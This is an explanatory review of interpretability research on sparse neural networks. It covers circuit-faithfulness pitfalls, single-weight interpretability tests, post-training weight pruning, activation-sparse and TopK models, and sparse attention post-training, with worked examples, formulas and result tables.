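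One way for a circuit to look better than it is involves *normalization*, a step that rescales a transformer's activations to a standard overall size. Suppose the activations just before the final normalization contain a signal of 10 for the right answer and unrelated activity of size 100. After scaling the total to size 1, the signal is

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2+100^2}}\approx 0.10$$

Now suppose a circuit keeps only a tenth of the signal but almost none of the unrelated activity, so that both have size 1. The signal after normalization is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. The circuit appears seven times as strong as the full model, although it produces a tenth as much evidence for the answer.

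Drori found that activations shrank during the search and that the final normalization scaled them back up. He prevented this by recording the scaling factors from the full model and using them in the circuit. With those factors, the signal in the example would be only about 0.01. He then needed much larger circuits to reach a given loss. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of pruned image classifiers, also limits this amplification when it compares circuits.

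On the task with two people, freezing the scaling factors led to circuits that generalized better in a model with 3,072 channels but worse in one with 1,024. Drori expected an improvement in both and thinks an unlucky choice of search settings could explain the difference.

The circuit also depends on what replaces the activations of the nodes that the search switches off:

| Replacement | Effect on the circuit |
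|---|---|
| Zero | Usually the smallest circuits in Drori's tests |
| The node's average activation | Larger circuits, but removes any variation the model may need |
| Its activation on a paired prompt | Misses any part that behaves the same on both prompts |
| Its activations on random inputs | A stricter test, which fewer circuits pass |

The third option has a clear weakness on tasks that involve variable names. If both prompts in a pair use the same name, switching activations between them doesn't change the name, so the search never finds the part of the model that copies it. Gao and colleagues chose average activations partly for this reason.

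Drori mostly set the nodes outside a circuit to zero because this gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages. With averages, matching a pronoun to a name took about 100 nodes. He later suspected that averages would have given more faithful circuits, so some of the faults he found may be milder in the circuits of Gao and colleagues, who used averages. But their circuits also fall short of *causal scrubbing*, a stricter test. It requires that the activations of irrelevant nodes can be replaced with random ones, and that two activations with supposedly the same meaning can be swapped.

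### Ablations chosen to break an explanation

Removing all the nodes outside a circuit at once can hide errors that cancel. Suppose two of these nodes add 3 and −3 to the score of the right answer. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so neither seems to matter, but removing only one changes it by 3. A better test would remove different subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes. With $m$ such nodes there are $2^m$ subsets, too many to try all of them, so the test can search for the most damaging one.

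Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, built this idea into their method for finding parts. They split each weight matrix of a dense language model into a sum of simple pieces and trained a second network to predict which pieces matter for each token. The model's output had to stay about the same when the other pieces were removed in any combination, including partial removals chosen to change the output as much as possible.

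They applied the method to a model with 67 million weights and found that people could understand many of the pieces. They also used the pieces to change how the model predicts emoticons. The method doesn't require sparse weights, since it looks for a set of pieces where only a few matter for any one input. Drori proposes a similar change for sparse models, in which researchers would first settle on a good measure of faithfulness, then search for circuits that satisfy it, and finally check whether sparse models still have smaller ones.

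Choosing the measure isn't easy. Drori ranked all the nodes by how much ablating each one hurt performance on the task, then checked how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit he examined scored badly. But many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere with no clear pattern, and he suspects they only keep the other activations in their normal range. If so, a circuit could leave them out and still explain how the model solves the task.

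### Sparse circuits without sparse training

Dense models take far less compute to train, so it would help if researchers could find sparse circuits in them directly, but reading their largest weights works poorly. A 2026 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, examined the combined weights that link two parts of a dense transformer through the residual stream. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, but removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01. Size is a better guide in a weight-sparse model, where only large connections are kept.

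Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, took a different approach. They approximated each weight matrix $W$ of a trained model as the product of two sparse matrices:

$$W\approx AB$$

Each column of $A$, together with the matching row of $B$, forms a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Researchers can ablate it much like a neuron. As a control, they also split a matrix into two dense matrices whose product was exactly the original. The resulting circuits needed more edges, so the advantage came from sparsity, not from splitting the matrix.

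They replaced all the attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small with sparse ones and then adjusted the remaining nonzero values. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model with the same number of nonzero weights that they trained to be sparse from the start. Their method used 20.6 million tokens and the sparse training used 2.9 billion, but the first figure excludes the text used to train GPT-2 originally.

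On two of four tasks, the two models had circuits of similar quality. On the other two, ablating the sparse model's circuits had almost no effect on its answers or improved them, so those circuits were not necessary. But this is a weak test of Gao and colleagues' approach, because about 32% of the sparse model's weights were nonzero, roughly 300 times the share in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, and Yan and colleagues didn't limit its activations.

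### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed single weights instead of searching for circuits, so their test doesn't depend on the effects of removing thousands of nodes at once. They sampled weights from the MLP layers of four models: one from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and Pythia-70m, a small dense language model trained on varied text.

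For each weight, they found the tokens where setting it to zero changed the model's predictions most. A language model read these passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To score a rule, the researchers compared how much of the lost accuracy came back when they restored the weight only where the rule held, and only where it didn't. If $\Delta$ is the increase in loss from removing the weight everywhere, and $\Delta_f$ and $\Delta_{\neg f}$ are the increases that remain in these two cases, then

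$$\text{score}=\min\left(1-\frac{\Delta_f}{\Delta},\;\frac{\Delta_{\neg f}}{\Delta}\right)$$

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.00040. Restoring it only on tokens where the rule holds leaves an increase of 0.00004, so 0.90 of the original increase is gone. Restoring it only on the other tokens leaves 0.00034, or 0.85 of the original increase. The score is the smaller fraction, 0.85, which is above the required 0.75. A rule also had to apply to at most half of all tokens, because restoring the weight wherever a nearly always true rule holds would remove almost all of the increase without showing what the weight does.

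The researchers chose the best rule for each weight on one sample of text and then tested it on others. A weight passed the strictest test only if its average score on ten new samples was high enough and clearly above what noise could produce. The percentage of nonzero weights that passed fell as the tests became stricter:

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
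| Sparse, Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, Drori | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, Drori | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

An earlier summary, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reported rates of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which match the middle column. The stricter test lowered all the rates but widened the relative gap between sparse and dense models. Lasting differences between weights accounted for about 85–90% of the variation in scores in the sparse models but only 47% in Pythia-70m, so many of Pythia-70m's apparent successes depended on which text the researchers used.

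The two models from Drori offer the cleanest comparison because they share an architecture and training text, though their losses were not matched. In the dense model, about 15 of every 1,000 weights pass. In the sparse model, 980 of every 1,000 weights are zero, and about two of the other 20 pass. Sparsity therefore leaves far fewer weights to explain, but most of the nonzero weights remain unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also count the zeros as interpretable, which makes the interpretable share of the whole model look very high.

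The exact rates depend on which language model writes the rules. Rates from four rule-writing models differed by up to about 30 percentage points, but the models being studied ranked in the same order each time. About a quarter of the most influential weights in the sparse models passed the strict test, so the successes were not mainly among weights with little influence.

Single weights could also be more specific than the neurons they feed. One neuron in the model from Gao and colleagues had nine nonzero input weights and responded mostly to numbers, but different weights mattered for numbers with one, two or three digits. A label such as "detects digits" was correct for the neuron but left out these differences between its weights.

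These rules predict when a weight matters but don't explain what it does. They also rarely use information beyond two or three neighboring tokens, and none included information such as whether a string was still open. A weight with a simple function that depends on such information would fail the test, so the true share of interpretable weights could be higher.

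## Removing weights after training

Training a language model to be sparse takes far more compute than training a dense one, so it would be convenient to train a dense model and delete most of its weights afterwards. Engineers have long used this method, called *weight pruning*, to make models smaller. It differs from node pruning, which is used to isolate a circuit. Pruned models can keep most of their accuracy, but in the most carefully controlled comparison, their circuits didn't shrink.

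### Choosing which weights to remove

*Magnitude pruning* removes the weights with the smallest absolute values and ignores how large the inputs are. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.1 on an input that is usually around 50, and a weight of 0.5 on an input that is usually around 1. Magnitude pruning removes the first weight because it is smaller, even though this changes the neuron's sum by about 5 and removing the second would change it by only about 0.5.

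This matters in large language models, where a few channels carry values about 100 times larger than the rest. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore multiply the size of each weight by the size of its input:

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

*Wanda* gives each weight the score $S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j\rVert_2$, where $W_{ij}$ is the weight from input $j$ to neuron $i$, and $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ is the square root of the summed squares of input $j$ over some sample text. If the method removed only one weight, $S_{ij}^2$ would equal the total squared change in the neuron's sum. When it removes many at once, their effects can add up or cancel, and the score does not include these interactions.

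Wanda ranks the weights of each neuron separately, so every neuron loses the same share of its inputs. It needs 128 passages of text and doesn't change the remaining weights. Removing half the weights of LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, lowered its average accuracy on seven tests from 60.0% to 54.2% with Wanda and to 46.9% with magnitude pruning. The largest model in that family, with 65 billion weights, lost 0.3 percentage points with Wanda.

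### What pruning can't rearrange

The earlier example of a rotated code shows why a pruned network may differ from one trained to be sparse. Two neurons represent a property with the code (0.71, 0.71), and a neuron in the next layer weights each by 0.71, giving a signal of 1. Removing either connection cuts the signal to 0.5.

Further training could restore the signal by doubling the remaining weight to 1.41. But if the same two neurons also represent a second property, with the code (0.71, −0.71), the reading neuron would then respond as strongly to the second property as to the first. Before pruning, the two neurons' contributions for the second property canceled.

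With the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1), a single connection would have been enough. A network trained with sparse weights can learn such codes during training, but pruning starts from whatever codes dense training produced. We might therefore expect pruned networks to have fewer connections but equally complicated parts, unless they are retrained enough to reorganize.

### Early studies of pruned networks

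In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) counted interpretable units in ResNet-50, an image classifier they trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared the image regions where each unit was most active with regions that people had labeled with concepts such as colors, textures and objects. They counted a unit as interpretable if the overlap was more than 5% of the two regions' combined area.

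Researchers removed 20% of a network's weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, retrained the network and repeated the process. After eight rounds, 16.8% of the weights ($0.8^8$) were left, and neither accuracy nor the number of interpretable units had fallen. The number of interpretable units barely dropped until more than 90% of the weights were gone, but it never rose meaningfully.

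The retrained networks mostly kept their old representations rather than learning new ones. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the previously interpretable units remained interpretable, and about 70% of those responded to the same concept as before.

Von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, also found no clear effect in another image classifier, GoogLeNet. The correlation between the share of weights removed and an automatic interpretability score was only 0.092. However, networks whose predictions had become nearly random could also score highly, so the score may miss differences that matter.

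*Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* reports a more favorable result for light to moderate pruning, which made *saliency maps* (maps of the pixels that most influence an answer) more focused and more faithful. Heavy pruning merged unrelated features, even though the network stayed accurate.

Other researchers looked at wiring instead of single units. Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020), in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, pruned 90% of the weights from multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every neuron initially connects to every neuron in the next layer. They then divided the neurons into groups $X_1,\dots,X_k$ and calculated the *normalized cut*:

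$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

Each term is the share of a group's total connection strength that leads outside the group, so a lower value means the network divides more cleanly into groups. The control was 320 shuffles of the weights within each layer, which kept the same weights and number of zeros.

All ten networks trained on pictures of clothing divided more cleanly than all their shuffled copies, as did seven of ten trained on handwritten digits. Only one of ten trained on small photographs did, and five of the others divided less cleanly than all their copies. The differences were also small. When divided into four groups, the clothing networks had an average normalized cut of 1.88, compared with 1.99 for their copies. This means that about 47% of a group's connection strength led outside the group, compared with about 50% in the copies.

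Pruning alone didn't produce this structure. Networks trained on random images that they couldn't learn to classify were no more clusterable after pruning than their shuffled copies. *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, which replaced the paper, added small convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Pruning did not make these networks more clusterable relative to shuffled copies. Neither version establishes that the groups do separate jobs, and Béna and Goodman's far more modular networks had shown only weak specialization.

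### Five levels of comparison

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Siyu Zhang tested whether pruning simplifies anything besides the weights. The main model was DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of its weights, then trained the pruned models for two more passes through the images to recover accuracy. Because this *finetuning* changes a model by itself, Zhang also finetuned an unpruned copy.

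The original model classified 83.7% of images correctly, and the finetuned dense copy 81.6%. With Wanda and finetuning on the correct labels, the pruned models reached 80.4% and 61.5%. The comparison covered five levels:

| Level and measure | Dense | Dense, finetuned | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Neurons: how well they separate a class (0.5 is chance) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
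| Sparse autoencoder latents: same measure | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.661 | – |
| Class circuits: share of all nodes | 15.0% | 0.24 points above dense, in a separate comparison | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Attribution maps: advantage over a random pixel order | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The *modularity gap* is the average normalized cut of shuffled copies minus that of the real network, so a larger gap means more modular weights. With 12 groups in each MLP layer, a gap of 1.03 means that the share of a group's connection strength leading outside the group was, on average, about 9 percentage points lower than in the shuffled copies. In the dense model, it was about 2 points lower.

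Most of the increase was due to which weights pruning had removed. When the shuffled copies kept their zeros in the same places, the gap at 70% was only 0.33.

The neurons of the 70% model were worse at separating classes than those of the original model. The finetuned control scored even lower, so the drop came from finetuning, and pruning recovered a little of the loss. In a second vision transformer, DeiT-B, pruning lowered the score further, so its effect on neurons isn't consistent.

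Attribution maps, which rank pixels by their importance to the answer, can also mislead. In a common test, pixels are deleted in the order of the map, and a quick loss of confidence counts as evidence of a good map. The pruned models lost confidence faster than the dense ones, even when the pixels were deleted in random order. They were more fragile, and their maps outperformed a random order by less.

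### Class circuits at equal fidelity

The circuit for a class is a small set of nodes that reproduces the full model's decision about whether an image belongs to that class. Zhang found these circuits with trained on-off switches, much as Gao and colleagues did, but added three safeguards. The circuits had to match the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels. Normalization could not amplify the activations that remained, a problem Drori had identified. Finally, Zhang compared circuits only at equal fidelity, measured by Cohen's kappa:

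$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the circuit and the model agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If a model assigns 30% of images to a class, a circuit that always outputs "no" agrees with it 70% of the time but has a kappa of 0. This correction matters for the 90% models, which often failed to recognize a class at all.

Across 100 classes, with an average kappa of 0.69, the dense model's circuits contained 15.0% of its 74,160 nodes, or about 11,100. The four models pruned with Wanda had circuits 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger (roughly 420 to 620 more nodes), and all four 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. In the separate comparison with the finetuned dense copy, finetuning added 0.24 points and pruning to 70% added another 0.58. Magnitude pruning increased circuit size the most, by 2.12 points.

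The circuits for different classes didn't become more separate either. Nodes found in at least 90% of the circuits made up 17.7% of an average circuit in the dense model and 19.7% in the finetuned 90% model.

The increase in circuit size is small and could partly reflect the pruned models' fragility. When Zhang replaced a random 10% of nodes with their average activations, the dense model kept 76% of its accuracy, models with 70% of their weights removed kept about half, and those with 90% removed kept almost none. The pruned models may need more intact nodes to work at all. When Zhang used activations from other images instead of averages, the 90% model's circuits were no longer clearly larger than the dense model's, but the 70% model's still were.

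The lack of any clear decrease is the stronger finding because it held for every alternative setting that kept the limit on normalization. In any case, a person couldn't read a circuit of 11,000 nodes in either kind of model.

### Why counting edges reverses the result

If Zhang had measured circuits by their weights instead of their nodes, pruning would have looked very successful. For every 100 weights in the dense model, the average circuits contain the following:

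| Model | Weights left | Share of these in a circuit | Weights in a circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100 | 22.8% | 22.8 |
| 70% removed | 30 | 24.2% | 7.3 |
| 90% removed | 10 | 24.9% | 2.5 |

By this count, the circuits are about three and nine times smaller. But removing 70% of a network's weights at random would also remove about 70% of the edges in any large set of nodes. The pruned circuits contain a slightly larger share of the surviving weights, so the decisions are no more concentrated than before.

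Pruning also did not reduce the number of nodes a person has to interpret. The 16-fold difference that Gao and colleagues found is in the number of edges too, though Drori's node counts partly support it.

### Uneven damage and the restoration test

A small loss of average accuracy can hide large losses in some classes. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *Selective Brain Damage*, trained 30 copies of ResNet-50 at each of several levels of sparsity and looked for classes whose accuracy changed by more or less than the average. Removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy by 4.1 points, but accuracy on muzzles fell by 16.9 points and accuracy on CD players rose by 4.7.

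At this level, the change in 582 of the 1,000 classes differed significantly from the average change. When only 10% of the weights were removed, the number fell to 51. The test has a false-positive rate of 5%, so about 50 classes would appear significant by chance, and the result at 10% is weak evidence that removing weights harms some classes more than others.

Zhang used this kind of damage to check whether the circuits contain what a class depends on. Zhang removed 70% of the dense model's weights without finetuning. For each class, Zhang then restored weights connecting nodes in that class's dense circuit and measured how much of the lost log-probability (the logarithm of the probability given to the right class) came back. As controls, Zhang restored the same number of weights from the circuits of other classes or from random sets of nodes. In another control, Zhang restored weights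 from outside the circuit that were in the same layers and had similar pruning scores.

With Wanda, restoring a class's own circuit undid 93% of the total damage, and none of the controls undid more than 42%. With magnitude pruning, restoring the circuit undid 81%. Wanda did the most damage to the American alligator class, whose accuracy fell from 92% to 48% and returned to 92% when its circuit was restored. In a stricter version of the test, the control restored exactly as many weights as the circuit in every layer and range of scores. For Wanda, the circuit undid 94% of the damage in this version, and the control undid 8%.

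This is good evidence that the search found parts of the dense model that matter for each class, which makes the size comparison more credible. However, the test covers only dense circuits, and a circuit can contain the right weights and still be larger than necessary. Classes with larger dense circuits also tended to lose more accuracy in the finetuned 90% models, with correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.5.

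### Rewriting weights instead of deleting them

Yan and colleagues also started from trained dense models, but they found smaller circuits. Their method rewrites a weight matrix $W$ as a product $AB$ of two sparse matrices, which adds new units between the old inputs and outputs. Suppose ten inputs each connect to ten outputs with a weight of 1, for a total of 100 weights. A single new unit that adds up the inputs and passes the sum to every output produces the same outputs with 20 connections. Pruning can't do this, because removing half of the 100 weights also removes about half the signal.

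To choose $A$ and $B$, they minimize the error on inputs $h$ from sample text, with a limit $K$ on the number of nonzero entries:

$$\min_{A,B}\;\mathbb{E}_h\lVert hW-hAB\rVert_2^2\quad\text{with}\quad \lVert A\rVert_0+\lVert B\rVert_0\le K$$

They first replaced a single MLP matrix with sparse factors in several language models, the largest being Qwen3.5-27B, before replacing all of GPT-2 Small's attention and MLP matrices. They compared the single-matrix results with a version of Bushnaq and colleagues' method and with *transcoders*, separate networks trained to imitate an MLP layer with few active units. To match fidelity, they compared circuits only when the models' losses before the circuit search were within 0.001 of each other. Under this condition, the sparse factors needed markedly fewer edges to keep or disrupt the same behavior.

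This doesn't contradict the results for pruning, because Yan and colleagues mainly compared several replacements for a dense matrix, whereas Zhang compared pruned models with the original and counted nodes. Yan and colleagues also used the number of edges as their main measure, which inherently favors sparse units. In the GPT-2 matrix they replaced, a densely connected unit has up to 3,840 edges, so a few such units make a large circuit.

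The new units might still be easier to understand. The researchers examined six high-ranking units from a circuit for comparing numbers. Four responded mainly to numbers, quantities or measurements, and two to syntax or names. The sample is small, and the researchers warn against treating every unit as independent or monosemantic.

### Why sparse training might work better

Zhang suggests that timing explains the contrast with weight-sparse language models, since training can organize a network around sparsity, while a pruned network keeps the organization it had when it was dense. The two-neuron example fits this explanation, as does the finding that networks trained for clusterability had smaller circuits. But Frankle and Bau reset their networks almost to the start of training, and the number of interpretable units still didn't rise. Their experiment is only a partial test, because they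 used already trained networks to choose which connections to keep, and they measured units instead of circuits.

The degree of sparsity differs greatly too. About one weight in ten remained in Zhang's sparsest models, compared with one in a thousand in those of Gao and colleagues. Raising sparsity from 70% to 90% did not make the circuits smaller, but that is weak evidence about what happens at 99.9%. Pruning to that level may never leave a useful model, since accuracy had already fallen by about 20 points at 90%.

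The tasks could matter just as much. Closing a quotation requires one fact about one earlier token, while telling an alligator from 999 other classes may require many shapes and textures. None of these studies separated this effect from the others. A study could do so by pruning a dense language model after training and searching for its circuits on the same Python tasks.

The search method has received the most testing, at least for pruned models. Zhang found that showing images one class at a time instead of shuffling them increased the apparent difference in circuit size for one 90% model from about 1.5 to 6.1 points. Without the limit on normalization, pruned circuits looked smaller than dense ones, but the difference was not statistically clear. The sparse language models haven't been compared as strictly, so some of their advantage could still come from the search method.

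Zhang proposes training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch. If the same search found circuits with fewer nodes in this model than in a pruned model with the same share of nonzero weights, the difference would probably be due to when the weights were made sparse, because the task and the degree of sparsity would be the same.

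## Limiting how many neurons and attention links are active

Weight-sparse training and pruning remove the same connections on every input. Researchers can also leave the connections in place and limit how much of the network is active at once, which is closer to the energy limit on firing in the brain. Limiting activity made single neurons in the small story model much easier to interpret. The effect is weaker and more disputed in the models that companies run with most of their parts inactive.

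### Making neurons compete

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to get sparse activity by changing the activation function. In the MLP layers of a transformer, they replaced the usual function with

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i=x_i\cdot\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Each neuron's summed input $x_i$ is multiplied by a fraction, and the fractions for the whole layer add up to 1. A neuron therefore keeps most of its activation only if its input is well above all the others.

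This weakens features that are spread over several neurons. For example, the function turns a feature with the code (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). If the code is rotated to (2, 2, 2, 2), its length stays the same, but the function shrinks it to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter of that length.

On its own, the new function hurt performance about as much as making the model 30–50% smaller. Adding a normalization step after it restored the lost performance. The final models, which had up to 50 billion weights, performed like ordinary models whose size was within 5% of theirs.

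Three of the researchers compared the neurons by reading passages that strongly activated each one, without knowing which model it came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and marked it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. One neuron responded to the word "die" only in German text, and others did the same for Dutch and Afrikaans.

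In the largest model, which had 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons from each model, that gap could easily be due to chance. A 16-layer model with the normalization step but the old activation function scored about halfway between the other two, so competition between neurons wasn't the only cause of the gain.

The normalization step could also restore features that the function had shrunk. Its rescaling cancels the sum in the denominator above, so these features could return to full strength whenever no single neuron dominated. One researcher sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". The neuron's weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after normalization than before it, though he did not do the sorting blind.

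The blind test couldn't detect these hidden features because it used only strong activations, measured before the normalization. Elhage and colleagues later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about the test, especially for models whose training favors clean strong activations. They also reasoned that if accuracy returned once the features could overlap again, the network probably benefits from superposition.

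### Eight active neurons out of 8,192

TopK is stricter because it sets every neuron outside the top k to exactly zero, and later rescaling cannot change that. Korznikov and colleagues used it in their five-layer model trained on stories written by GPT-4.

In the test of 100 random neurons from each model, GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from the passages that activated it most, then used the description to sort 20 new passages, half of which activated the neuron:

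| Model | Neurons per layer | Share sorted correctly | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 8 active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Guessing | – | 0.5 | – |

Some of the sparse model's lead may come from its neurons firing rarely, on about one token in a thousand on average. The test's sample of active passages also favored strong activations. As a partial check, the researchers read passages with strong, medium and weak activations for 20 random neurons, and they could describe all 20. One responds to planning verbs such as "discuss", another to loud noises, and a third to the lesson a character learns at the end of a story.

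### What the extra width costs

To see how much extra width a sparse model needs, Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and limits and fitted the formula

$$L\approx 1.696\,M^{-0.038}\,K^{-0.015}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $K$ is the number of active neurons and $M$ is the layer's width divided by the 256 channels of the residual stream. It accounts for 94% of the variation in loss.

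Lowering $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the predicted loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times wider offsets this increase. The formula also roughly predicts the result of the main comparison. If all 1,024 neurons of the dense model count as active, a layer with eight active neurons should need to be about seven times wider to match its loss, and the actual factor was eight.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that moderate widening can make up for strong sparsity. Compute is a bigger obstacle than the formula implies, because the model has to calculate the inputs of all 8,192 neurons to find the eight largest. Even if the layer then skipped every inactive neuron, it would need about four times as many multiplications as the dense layer with the same loss. Very wide layers also have more dead neurons. At twice the width with $K=8$, 22.9% were dead, compared with 3.5% in the main model.

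A study of chess models also found that width and sparsity help together. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, trained transformers on the written moves of chess games and looked for neurons that tracked properties of the board. They scored each property by its best neuron, using *F1*:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of the neuron's positive predictions that are correct, and $R$ is the share of true cases it detects. Wider layers scored higher, partly because they offer more candidates for the best neuron. The effect of sparsity is more convincing because it also appeared among models of the same width. The effect was larger in bigger models, though the sparsest setting wasn't always the best.

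### Circuits for single predictions

With so few active neurons, the circuit behind a single prediction can be very small. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the story model assigns a probability of 0.98 to "eat". Korznikov and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on this probability and added them to a circuit until it worked nearly as well as the full model. They measured

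$$F=\frac{P_{\text{circuit}}}{P_{\text{full}}},\qquad C=\frac{P_{\text{ablated}}}{P_{\text{full}}}$$

where $P_{\text{circuit}}$ is the probability of "eat" with all other neurons set to zero, and $P_{\text{ablated}}$ is its probability with only the circuit set to zero. An ideal circuit has $F=1$ and $C=0$.

Eleven neurons gave $F=0.95$ and $C=0.2$. Some respond to the words "for", "something" and "to", others to a named character or to hunger, and later ones promote verbs such as "eat". Forcing the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made the model less likely to predict "eat" and more likely to predict unrelated verbs such as "spin". Ablating 11 random neurons changed almost nothing.

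They repeated the search on 15 more prompts. Of all 16 prompts, 15 had a circuit of at most 50 neurons with $F$ of at least 0.95, and the median size was 12. Many of these circuits were sufficient but not necessary. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but the model kept 90% of its confidence without them. Other neurons must support the same answer, and someone who examined only these three would miss them.

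The small numbers are less surprising given that the search can ignore inactive neurons. At most 40 MLP neurons are active per token across the five layers, or about 400 for a ten-word prompt. The circuits also leave out the attention layers, and each covers only one sentence, while Gao and colleagues looked for circuits that handle a whole task. Korznikov and colleagues did not extract circuits from their dense models, so it is unclear how much smaller the sparse models' circuits are.

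Setting neurons to zero is at least a natural choice in this model, because nearly every neuron is at zero on nearly every token. In Drori's weight-sparse models, zero could be far from a node's usual value.

### Squeezing the neurons into a narrower layer

The sparse model also let Korznikov and colleagues watch polysemantic neurons form. The theory of superposition holds that a dense layer approximates a wider, sparser one, but in an ordinary language model nobody knows what the wider layer would contain. In the sparse model, the researchers had a wide layer whose neurons they could mostly interpret. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of the sparse model's middle layer from the same inputs. The dense layer's error was about 8% of the variation in those outputs.

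To match the two layers, the researchers measured each dense neuron's average activity when a given sparse neuron was active. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the activity linked to one sparse neuron. In the other direction, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the activity linked to one dense neuron. These numbers are consistent, because the sparse layer has eight times as many neurons, and 20 dense partners for each of them works out to an average of 160 sparse partners per dense neuron.

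One dense neuron combined four sparse neurons with unrelated functions. One promoted body parts after "own", another promoted verbs after "they", a third promoted "again" or "in" after "together", and a fourth promoted expressions of time after "upon". The dense neuron's meaning looks arbitrary unless we know these four functions.

Average activity alone could link neurons that merely respond to similar text, so the researchers also compared weights. For each dense neuron, they averaged the weights of its sparse partners in proportion to each partner's influence. This average had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the dense neuron's own weights (1 would mean the same direction), compared with 0.15 after shuffling. The dense neurons were therefore built partly from the sparse ones.

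Sparse neurons that often fired together were also linked to similar sets of dense neurons. But two neurons that fire on the same tokens will have similar averages by this measure however the dense layer stores them. The result therefore doesn't show whether the dense layer differs from the toy models, in which features share neurons most easily when they seldom occur together.

### Removing links between tokens

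Limiting the number of active neurons does not limit the links in the attention layers. In an ordinary attention head, every token takes at least a little information from every earlier one, so a person tracing a prediction has to decide which of these links matter. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training existing language models to remove most of the links.

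They added a gate $A_{ij}$ to the link through which token $i$ reads from token $j$. The gate is either open (1) or closed (0), and the head's query $q_i$ and key $k_j$ determine the probability that it opens:

$$P(A_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-q_i^\top k_j}}$$

A closed gate removes the link completely. Training then minimizes the expected number of open gates, provided that the prediction loss $L$ stays at or below a target $\tau$:

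$$\min_\theta\sum_l\mathbb{E}|A_l|\quad\text{with}\quad L\le\tau$$

where $A_l$ contains the gates in layer $l$. In practice, training minimizes $\sum_l\mathbb{E}|A_l|+\lambda(L-\tau)$ and keeps adjusting $\lambda$. When the loss is above the target, $\lambda$ rises and accuracy gets priority. When the loss is below it, $\lambda$ falls and more gates close. Nobody has to guess the right strength for the penalty, and the final model has nearly the same loss as the original by design.

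| Model | Loss before | Target loss | Links still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B (7 billion weights) | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Each GPT-2 text had 64 tokens, which allows 2,080 links per head from a token to itself or an earlier one. With 0.22% of them active, about five remain. Most tokens therefore attend to nothing in a given head, which ordinary attention doesn't allow because its weights must add up to 1. Dense models often put unneeded attention on the first token. In the sparse GPT-2, this pattern almost disappeared after the first few layers, probably because a head no longer had to attend to any token.

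The circuits also shrank. Draye and colleagues ranked attention heads by their importance for a task and counted how many they needed to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. To copy a letter from earlier in a sequence, GPT-2 needed 61 heads before the extra training and 9 after it. Across all tasks and both models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

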